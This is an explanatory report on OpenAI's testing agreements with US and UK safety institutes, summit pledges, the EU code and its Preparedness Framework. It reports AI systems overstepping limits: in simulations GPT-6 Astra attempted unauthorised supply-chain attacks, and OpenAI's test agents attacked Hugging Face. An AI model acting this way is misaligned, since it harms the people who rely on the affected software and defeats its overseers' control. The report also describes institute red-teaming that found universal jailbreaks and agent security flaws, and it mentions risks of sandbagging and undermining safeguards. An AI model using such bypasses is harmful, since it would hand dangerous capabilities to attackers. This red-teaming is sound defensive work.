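# OpenAI's dealings with AI safety institutes, international summits and the EU Code of Practice

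## The institutes, summits and codes that OpenAI deals with

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, has made a series of agreements with governments about the safety of its AI models. In June 2023 it promised Britain early access to its models, and in July it made voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and openness. In 2024 it signed a testing agreement with the US government's AI safety institute and joined 15 other companies in a public pledge at a summit in Seoul. By early 2025 it also had an agreement with Britain's institute. It signed the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in 2025 and another voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026. Of these, only the European code is tied to a law under which a regulator can fine the company.

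### What a safety institute can and cannot do

A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks but cannot license or ban them. Its staff can ask a company for access to a model, run their own tests, tell the company what they found and publish results or guidance. The institute cannot compel a company to give access, and the company still decides whether to release a model even if the tests find something alarming.

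Much of this work is pre-deployment evaluation, in which outsiders test a model before the public can use it. One method is red-teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses. For example, a red-teamer might try to coax a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon. Companies describe such tests, along with a model's risks and safeguards, in a system card, the report they publish with the model. Readers therefore depend on the company's account of an institute's findings unless the institute publishes its own.

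The British and American institutes date from the same week of November 2023. Britain's grew out of a government taskforce on advanced AI and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It had no statutory basis when it started, and the government said at the launch that the institute was not a regulator. In February 2025, within days of a summit in Paris, the government changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. In Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025), the political scientist Rob Reich linked the new name to a wider shift among governments from safety towards economic opportunity and national interest.

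The US AI Safety Institute was founded after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It was housed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Commerce Department, and continued after President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to NIST (2025), CAISI would stay within the agency and serve as industry's main point of contact in the government.

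The US institute is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The renaming is probably based on Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026 and which, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence". *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that agencies must use "Super Intelligence" in their websites, reports and other non-statutory material, but that existing statutes, regulations and contracts do not change. NIST announced that it was updating its wording to match. The institute's new name was in use by 12 October, when Reuters published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), so the renaming most likely happened in the two weeks after the order. Since the order leaves existing contracts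 unchanged, the new name by itself should not affect the institute's agreement with OpenAI.

Lutnick and Trump could make these changes without Congress because no statute fixed the institute's name or duties. In June 2026, a House committee was still advancing a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to put the institute into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Until such a bill passes, an administration can reshape or close the institute about as easily as the Trump administration renamed it.

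The US institute's duties have changed along with its name. In 2024 NIST described the institute's purpose as advancing the science of AI safety and addressing the risks of advanced AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* now lists guidelines and voluntary security standards first among its tasks. The institute is also to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. Its other tasks include assessing foreign systems for hidden backdoors and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The office that tests OpenAI's models may therefore argue against rules that OpenAI has to follow in Europe.

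The US institute has few resources for all this. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, put its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. In April 2026 its new director lost the job within days. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. In August members of Congress began asking why the institute had stopped publishing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. By then, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support.

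NIST's news list includes newer items that NIST published under the name CAISSI, including practices for responding to incidents and a draft guide, open for comment until February 2027, on measuring how much AI adds to what people can do. These items are guidance for companies and testers, not test results for an American company's model.

The institute's independence is also in question. In October, Reuters cited a report by the news site The Information that three of the institute's senior officials would move to the White House and report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. Two former officials gave the Associated Press a similar account. Some critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others expect that being closer to the president would give the institute more standing and perhaps more money.

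Trump opened a separate route for government testing in June 2026 by signing Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, decides which models have strong enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models". The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The head of NIST has only a consulting role. Under a closing clause, none of this authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance, so developers can still decline.

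### The summits

Governments have held four international summits on AI at which companies also made or discussed promises:

- Bletchley Park, England, November 2023: 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI.
- Seoul, May 2024: OpenAI and 15 other companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.
- Paris, February 2025: the emphasis moved to economic opportunity, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the final statement.
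- New Delhi, February 2026: India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the first of the series in a developing country.

### Three kinds of instrument

OpenAI's promises take the form of confidential testing agreements, public pledges and a code tied to a law.

The August 2024 testing agreement between OpenAI and the US institute is a memorandum of understanding, a form that usually records intentions without creating enforceable duties. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* (2024) outlines the terms. The US institute receives access to major new models before and after their release, and plans to work with the British institute to send OpenAI suggestions for safety improvements. NIST did not publish the memorandum with the announcement, so outsiders cannot tell from the announcement how many days of access count as enough, which versions of a model OpenAI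 must hand over, or what either side may disclose. The institute's staff know whether they received access, but if they did not, they can only complain or end the arrangement.

Anyone can read OpenAI's public pledges and compare them with what the company does. These pledges include the July 2023 commitments, the Seoul commitments and the accord that OpenAI and other companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. The companies accepted four layers of oversight, including internal controls, outside audits and scrutiny by their boards, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The accord creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala noted in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary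 Super Intelligence Accord* (2026). Trump spoke of "tremendous self-policing", and by early November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies.

A company that breaks a public pledge mainly risks embarrassment. It may also prompt new legislation, or face a claim under general consumer law that it misled the public, but these consequences are indirect and uncertain.

The EU Code works differently because a statute backs it. Signing it is voluntary, but is one way for a company to show that it meets its binding duties under the EU AI Act. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, can demand information and evaluate models. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act. A signatory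 that departs from the code has to prove compliance with the Act by other means.

| Instrument | Who can read the terms | Who checks | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreement (US institute, 2024) | The company and the institute; the public has a summary | The institute's staff | Possible end of the cooperation; no known penalty |
| Public pledge (White House 2023 and 2026, Seoul 2024) | Anyone | The company, its auditors, journalists and researchers | Reputation, and perhaps stricter laws later |
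| Code tied to a law (EU Code, 2025) | Anyone | The AI Office | Closer scrutiny, and fines if the company has also breached the AI Act |

### How OpenAI came in

OpenAI made its first promise of this kind to Britain. In June 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would give the British government "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. Sunak gave no dates and named no models, so it was later hard to tell whether the companies had kept their word. By February 2025, OpenAI could at least point to British tests of its models o1-preview and o1.

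The White House commitments followed on 21 July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, agreed to eight points. They promised to have their own staff and outsiders red-team their models, to share information about risks with governments and one another, and to protect model weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a copy of a model. They also promised to let outsiders report vulnerabilities, to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images, to publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, to study risks to society and to apply AI to problems such as disease and climate change. Most of the commitments covered only models more powerful than those already on the market. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on the same matters came into force.

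Three months later OpenAI reported its progress in *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (OpenAI, 2023), a response to the British government's request that leading developers set out their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. Its longest passages cover the testing of GPT-4, the company's strongest model at the time. Outside experts had examined whether the model could help people build nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons, whether it increased cyber risks, what could go wrong when it used other software tools, and whether it could copy itself.

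In the weapons tests, red-teamers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 alone would not enable someone to build a weapon, but that the model made obscure public information easier to find and understand. Cybersecurity experts found that GPT-4 could explain some flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at writing programs to exploit them. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested early versions and found them ineffective at gathering resources and replicating on their own.

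These results are for a 2023 model and come from OpenAI's own summary of its testers' work. They are also weak evidence that the July commitments changed anything, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 four months earlier, in March. The image generator DALL-E 3 is a better test case, since OpenAI called it its first major release after the commitments. The company had it red-teamed for weapons-related uses and published a system card before making it available in ChatGPT. It also published a card for GPT-4's new ability to interpret images before adding that ability to ChatGPT.

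In the paper, OpenAI also announced a Preparedness Framework, its own rules for measuring severe risks and deciding when a model may be developed or released. It published the first version that December. OpenAI also repeated its promise to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by June 2023 to a team working on the control of AI much smarter than people. It disbanded that team in May 2024.

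At the Bletchley summit on 1 and 2 November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States, Britain and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the European Union. No company signed it. The signatories recognised that advanced AI could cause serious harm, agreed to cooperate in studying it, and said that developers had a particularly strong responsibility for safety. On the second day, a smaller group of governments met with companies, including OpenAI, and the British chair issued a statement on safety testing. The participants accepted that governments as well as developers should help test the next generation of models before and after release, especially for risks to national security and society. They set no deadlines or penalties and left the terms of access to later talks.

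In a post before the Paris summit, however, OpenAI (2025) called itself "a signatory to both the Bletchley Declaration" and the Seoul commitments. It did not sign the Bletchley Declaration. OpenAI may have had the testing statement in mind, since the same post refers to "voluntary commitments" from Bletchley. The difference matters to anyone trying to hold the company to its commitments, because the Declaration contains no pledge by OpenAI, whereas the testing statement at least records that the company accepted a role for governments in examining its models.

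## How the US and UK institutes test OpenAI's models

The US institute tests OpenAI's models under the agreement of 29 August 2024. According to NIST, the agreement provides for access to major new models and joint research on how to measure models' capabilities and risks and reduce those risks. NIST announced a similar agreement with Anthropic, a rival developer, on the same day. Both agreements are memoranda without legal force (Jackson 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). A NIST spokesperson said the agency would not share the texts because of "commercial sensitivities" (Nextgov/FCW, *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing*).

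OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the agreement and said it was important for such testing to happen at the national level. That same week, California's legislature had passed SB 1047, a bill that would have penalised developers for breaking state safety rules. OpenAI had written to lawmakers with its concerns about the bill, and Jackson read Altman's remark as a dig at it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month later.

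Britain had asked for access earlier, and around the Bletchley summit of November 2023 four major developers agreed to let the UK institute (AISI) test their models before release. In late April 2024 Politico reported that three of the four had not yet done so, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, which did not name the three. AISI had announced in February that it had begun pre-deployment testing, so at least one company had probably given it a model by then. When Computer Weekly asked the British government whether it would make such commitments mandatory, a spokesperson replied that the agreements just reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

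### The joint evaluation of o1

The two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release on 5 December 2024. OpenAI had trained o1 to reason through a problem at length before answering. The institutes examined its abilities in cybersecurity, biology, and software and AI development. They compared it with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of which were already on the market.

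Staff at the two institutes first ran trial versions of the tests on a small set of tasks, checked the results for technical faults, and adjusted their prompts and software (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They then ran the full set of tasks, fixed more faults and ran it again.

In many tests o1 worked as an agent, meaning it could take a series of actions with software tools. The model proposed a command, the institutes' software ran it on an isolated virtual computer, and the model received the output and proposed the next command. This continued until the model finished the task or ran out of steps. Cybersecurity specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also read records of the American cyber tests.

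The main scores are in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* and the technical report:

| Test | Institute | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges | US | 45% | 35% |
| Cybersecurity tasks at the level of a technical non-expert | UK | 79% | 90% |
| Cybersecurity tasks at the level of an apprentice | UK | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models | US | 48% | 49% |
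| Software engineering | UK | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK | 57% | 58% |

In the cyber tests, a model passed a challenge if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. O1 solved every challenge in the US institute's tests that any comparison model solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them did. This was the only clear advance the institutes found, but the standard error on each of the two US scores was about eight percentage points, so the ten-point lead is fairly uncertain.

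The British apprentice-level result is weaker evidence because it comes from only 13 tasks. The institutes also reported o1's score inconsistently, as 46% in the technical report's summary, level with the best comparison model, but as 36% in the results section and in NIST's post.

In biology, the US institute found o1 about as good as the best comparison models on multiple-choice questions about laboratory research. Without extra tools, o1 did worse than human experts in every category except reading tables from scientific papers. It did better with specialist software, especially on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The UK institute also tested o1 on biology but did not publish its findings.

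Several of the stated limits suggest that the scores may understate what o1 could do. The institutes tested an early version that had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, and they had to work around these faults. They also had little time, and they spent much less on each task than hiring a person to do it would have cost. The early version lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public version, so the tests could not show how well the public version would resist misuse.

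US AISI and UK AISI warned readers not to treat the results as a sign of whether o1 was "safe or appropriate for release". The institutes gave OpenAI their findings before the release but did not publish them until 18 December, thirteen days after it. OpenAI's o1 system card mentioned the evaluations but left out the results.

### Longer work on safeguards in 2025

In 2025 both institutes spent more time attacking OpenAI's protections. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes their work.

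The US institute examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer and use websites on a person's behalf. OpenAI gave the institute early access so its staff could learn how the system worked, and they red-teamed the product after its release in July. They found two previously unknown security flaws that, under certain conditions, could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

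The institute's staff first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. After further analysis, they built an attack that got past those protections about half the time. They reported it at once, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. A short test before release might well have ended with the staff's first conclusion, but the public was already using the product when they found the attack.

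The UK institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Its staff looked for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past a model's safeguards for many forbidden requests. OpenAI gave them prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse, and versions of its models with some of the built-in refusals removed. It also let them read the written reasoning of the AI models it uses to monitor conversations. OpenAI switched off some defences so that the testers could examine others separately, and disabled the system that would normally have banned their accounts.

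The two teams met about once a week. The institute sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded by changing its products, correcting its policy enforcement and retraining some of its monitoring systems. The testers would then try again. According to OpenAI, the institute concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned an ordinary attacker.

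Most of this detail comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in presenting the work as a success, but the institutes confirmed the outline. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK institute the in-depth access it needed, including non-public tools and details of safeguards. In NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), the US institute referred to "concrete security improvements". Both institutes directed readers to the companies' own posts for details.

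### More partners and closer ties

In July 2025 OpenAI and Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology signed a non-binding memorandum. It mostly concerned investment in data centres and the use of AI in public services, but it also provided for OpenAI to share more technical information with the UK institute.

In February 2026 OpenAI promised $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK institute created for independent research on making AI systems behave as intended, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* (2026). Renaissance Philanthropy, a charity, administers the grant. The institute put the fund's total at £27 million that month, so OpenAI's share is roughly a fifth. The money is for outside researchers and does not pay for tests of OpenAI's models, but it makes the company a major donor to a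 project run by one of its testers.

Paul Christiano, a senior technical adviser at the US institute who has worked on evaluating advanced models, is joining the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent, according to the OpenAI Foundation. He will sit on the committee that oversees safety and security across the company. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, which tested GPT-4 for OpenAI. His experience could make the committee a better critic of the company, but the institute could find it harder to be blunt about OpenAI's models if its senior staff may move to OpenAI's board.

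In May 2026 the US institute signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. Until then, OpenAI had been one of only two companies with such agreements. Machine Herald (2026), a news site written by AI, cited NIST as saying that the institute had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The new terms reportedly follow the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. If the agreements were renegotiated, the 2024 announcement no longer reliably describes what OpenAI has agreed to.

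On 23 October 2026 OpenAI added NASK as a partner, a state-owned research institute in Warsaw whose AI Safety Research Center serves as Poland's safety institute. They will work together on evaluating advanced systems, finding weaknesses and improving safeguards, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI signs AI safety research deal with Poland's NASK institute*. NASK also runs the national team that responds to cyberattacks, which had been using OpenAI's cybersecurity models since July. OpenAI says the models helped the team find six flaws in a company's router software, all since fixed. The agreement came after OpenAI disclosed that its test agents had attacked the Hugging Face platform.

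### Whether a finding has held back a release

The main objection to all these arrangements is that OpenAI chooses what the institutes may see and can release a model whatever they find. OpenAI replies, based on the work in 2025, that continuing collaborations "can go deeper and yield more value" than one-off tests before a release. The flaws in ChatGPT Agent and the many rounds of biosecurity testing support that claim. But it only addresses how much testers can discover, not what happens when they discover something serious. Two British tests in 2026 are more useful on that point.

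The first was of GPT-5.5, in the spring. Experts at the UK institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied for the test, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI said it then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking whether the final version worked, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also noted.

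The second was of GPT-5.6, a family of three models that OpenAI released to the public on 9 July 2026. OpenAI acknowledged in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that the UK institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours. Some of the jailbreaks allowed the model to carry out long tasks such as finding flaws in software and writing programs to exploit them. By launch OpenAI had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks in the institute's reports, but the institute expected more testing to turn up similar ones. OpenAI released the models anyway and promised further tests.

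OpenAI had arguments for going ahead. Unlike real attackers, the testers could see the monitors' reasoning and immediately learn what the safeguards had flagged. OpenAI considers it likely that every model has some universal jailbreaks, so it aims to make them slow and difficult to find. It also relies on account bans and other barriers to stop an attacker who gets past one defence. In its own tests, the models could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets without human help. These are reasons to think the remaining risk was tolerable, but OpenAI alone made that judgement.

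The US government briefly held back GPT-5.6. On 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order on voluntary government access to powerful models before release, and OpenAI said that week that it would comply (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI Will Let The US Government Review Its AI Models Before Release*). Later that month, the White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at first. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

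Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI used milder wording in public, writing in its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), dated 26 June, that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. There were about 20 partners, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*.

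The US institute then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration approved a wide release after the tests and further meetings. A White House official rejected that description, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

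The official was right about the order, which rules out mandatory licensing. But the Commerce Department could pressure companies in other ways. That same month it had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's most powerful models, which in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw them. OpenAI had reason to worry about refusing a request from the same administration.

This is the closest the public record comes to showing that an institute's testing affected a release date, but the evidence is weak. The White House offices made their request before the additional tests. A source told Axios that the government had stepped in because GPT-5.6 was about as capable as Anthropic's Mythos model. None of the accounts mentions a test result that made the government extend the preview or OpenAI change the models. The preview lasted 13 days, and Altman had told staff at the start that he hoped for a wide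 release a "couple of weeks later". Still, OpenAI complained that the hold had kept its best tools from developers and companies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday*.

OpenAI delayed another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September 2026. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributed the decision to concerns among OpenAI's own researchers and mentioned no institute.

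On the same day, AISI reported that in simulations the earlier GPT-6 Astra had attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than previous OpenAI models. The two concerns are similar, and OpenAI may have known of the British result before it made its decision, but there is no public evidence that the result caused the delay.

The institutes have therefore led OpenAI to change its safeguards several times, sometimes before a release, but no published finding of theirs is known to have stopped or postponed a release. Because of confidentiality, outsiders might never have heard if OpenAI had delayed a launch after a bad result.

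### OpenAI's plan for the US institute

A week after OpenAI released GPT-5.6, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, argued that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced models and that a stronger US institute should provide the lasting capacity to do so. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, also supported independent audits, incident reporting, strong security standards and whistleblower protections.

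Lehane complained that the current system was inconsistent. The government was testing models before it had finished the framework meant to set standards and timelines, though the administration hoped to have it ready by early August. Lehane wanted companies to be able to expect the same process each time. That is a reasonable request after the improvised handling of GPT-5.6, and it would also help the institute's staff, who could plan their tests around known dates.

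The plan would also limit the states' role. Lehane endorsed the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, but argued that states should leave highly technical reviews and major national security risks to federal experts, who have access to classified systems. That would spare OpenAI several testers with different demands. It would also make the quality of government testing depend largely on one small, thinly funded institute.

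Lehane wrote that democratic governments, "not solely" the leading companies, should make the critical decisions about AI, but he did not propose letting the institute block a release.

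## What OpenAI promised in Seoul and argued in Paris

Neither institute can block a release, so whether a dangerous model reaches the public depends largely on OpenAI's own rules. In Seoul, OpenAI promised to publish such rules and follow them. The promise was part of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024, the first day of the summit. The 16 original signatories also included Google, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai, and more organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

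### The Seoul commitments

The commitments cover only "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available. The full text is in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In its eight numbered paragraphs, the companies promised to:

1. Assess a model's risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should also consider the results of outside tests, including those by governments.
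2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, explain how they chose them, give examples, and monitor how close their models come.
3. Explain how they will keep risks below the thresholds, for instance by changing a model's behaviour or protecting its weights from theft.
4. Set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. They may continue only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below it. In the extreme case, they must not develop or release the model at all.
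5. Keep improving their methods for all of this.
6. Follow the first five paragraphs, and assign people and resources to the work.
7. Tell the public how they are doing so, unless that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They should share more detail with trusted parties such as their home governments.
8. Explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess their risks, their safety frameworks and their adherence to those frameworks.

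The companies also promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. They could change their approach later if they publicly explained why.

Each company chooses its own thresholds, so two companies could set very different ones and both comply. Governments should have a say, but only "as appropriate". Each company also judges whether its safeguards have brought a risk back below the threshold, and no outside body has to agree.

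The commitments left this latitude partly because methods for measuring AI risks were still immature. In the UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, welcomed the emphasis on refining approaches as the science develops. In the same announcement, Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, said he expected the commitments to help the public judge whether companies were doing enough. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio praised the promise to halt dangerous models but said that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany it.

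### OpenAI's rules before Paris

OpenAI met the Paris deadline about 14 months early because it had published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. On the day of the Seoul announcement, OpenAI (2024) described the commitments as "aligning with steps we have already taken". The framework's existence is therefore not evidence that Seoul changed OpenAI's behaviour. Whether the company followed its rules, and how it later changed them, is better evidence.

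OpenAI restated the rules in February 2025 in a progress report for the Paris summit, *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*. The company rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and autonomy, the ability to act without human direction. It did this before and after adding safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and continue developing it only if that rating was high or lower.

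A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff reviewed the evidence and advised the company's leaders, who made the decisions. A board committee could delay a major release until its safety concerns were resolved. These arrangements are a reasonable response to the sixth paragraph of the Seoul commitments, which covers internal responsibilities.

OpenAI's answers to the second and eighth paragraphs were less detailed. It listed outside testers, including the non-profit METR, the research group Apollo Research and the two government institutes. But it did not say whether any government had helped set its thresholds, or whether anyone outside the company checked that it followed the framework.

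### The release of deep research

On 2 February 2025, OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that searches the internet and writes reports, without publishing a system card. The tool was available to subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which cost $200 a month. Five days later, in its post for the Paris summit, OpenAI promised to publish a system card "before we expand access".

OpenAI published the card on 25 February, 23 days after the launch. That same day it began offering the tool to subscribers paying $20 a month (Willison, 2025). The company therefore kept its promise almost exactly, but these new users had no time to study the card first, and Pro subscribers had already been using the tool for more than three weeks without it.

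OpenAI rated deep research medium risk in all four areas, the highest rating that still allowed release, according to the *Deep research System Card* (2025). It said it did safety testing and Preparedness evaluations before launching the tool to Pro users. If so, the tool met the Preparedness Framework's release rule before launch, and OpenAI was late only in publishing the evidence.

The Seoul commitments call for public reporting of what models can and cannot do, but set no deadline for each release. OpenAI had made a more specific promise to the White House in 2023, to publish reports on all significant new public releases. *We're in Deep Research*, a commentary on the launch, called the missing card "strongly against the spirit" of both sets of commitments. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher quoted there, regretted that the company had not offered even a brief account of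 its red-teaming.

The delay was more serious because deep research ran on an early version of o3, a more powerful model that OpenAI had not yet released on its own. Paying customers could use some of o3's abilities before outsiders could read about the risks. Anyone willing to pay for a $200 subscription could be among the first users, though OpenAI could reply that the price kept that group small.

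### The April 2025 revision

On 15 April 2025 OpenAI published the first revision of the framework since 2023. It dropped the low and medium levels and kept High and Critical, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). A model at High could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while one at Critical could create new ones. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would prioritize risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy.

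| | December 2023 rules | April 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Main risk areas | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; autonomy | Cybersecurity; biological and chemical threats; AI self-improvement |
| Release | Rating of medium or lower after safeguards | At High or above, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Further development | Rating of high or lower after safeguards | At Critical, safeguards must also "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development |

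OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of subjects for further research, which also includes a model's ability to copy itself, undermine its safeguards and deliberately underperform in tests. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would address the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) found experts divided over the changes.

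The most disputed addition lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the overall danger has changed, judge that relaxing the requirements does not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and announce the adjustment. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

One argument for this clause is that withholding one more model may protect few people if a dangerous capability is already widely available. But the clause weakens the assurance that the Seoul thresholds were meant to give, because another company's carelessness can change what OpenAI considers acceptable, and OpenAI alone decides whether the conditions hold.

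The Seoul commitments allow such revisions but require companies to publish their reasons, which OpenAI did. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, thought the new version was better organised and gave more attention to the dangers of models that pursue unintended goals inside the company. But he objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it did not say how certain OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked, and so "isn't much of a commitment".

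### Astra, the first Critical model

OpenAI first had to apply the Critical rules in August 2026. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explained the two ways a model can reach that level under the framework. A model qualifies if it can find serious, previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

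OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. A White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI had voluntarily told the US government it would delay the model's release.

The company was also dealing with the attack on Hugging Face, which involved a different unreleased model. After that attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

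The attack also exposed a weakness in the framework. The 2025 rules called for safeguards during development once a model reached the Critical level, but OpenAI had not yet placed any model at that level. OpenAI said in August that it needed an approach beyond the existing framework. It was rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

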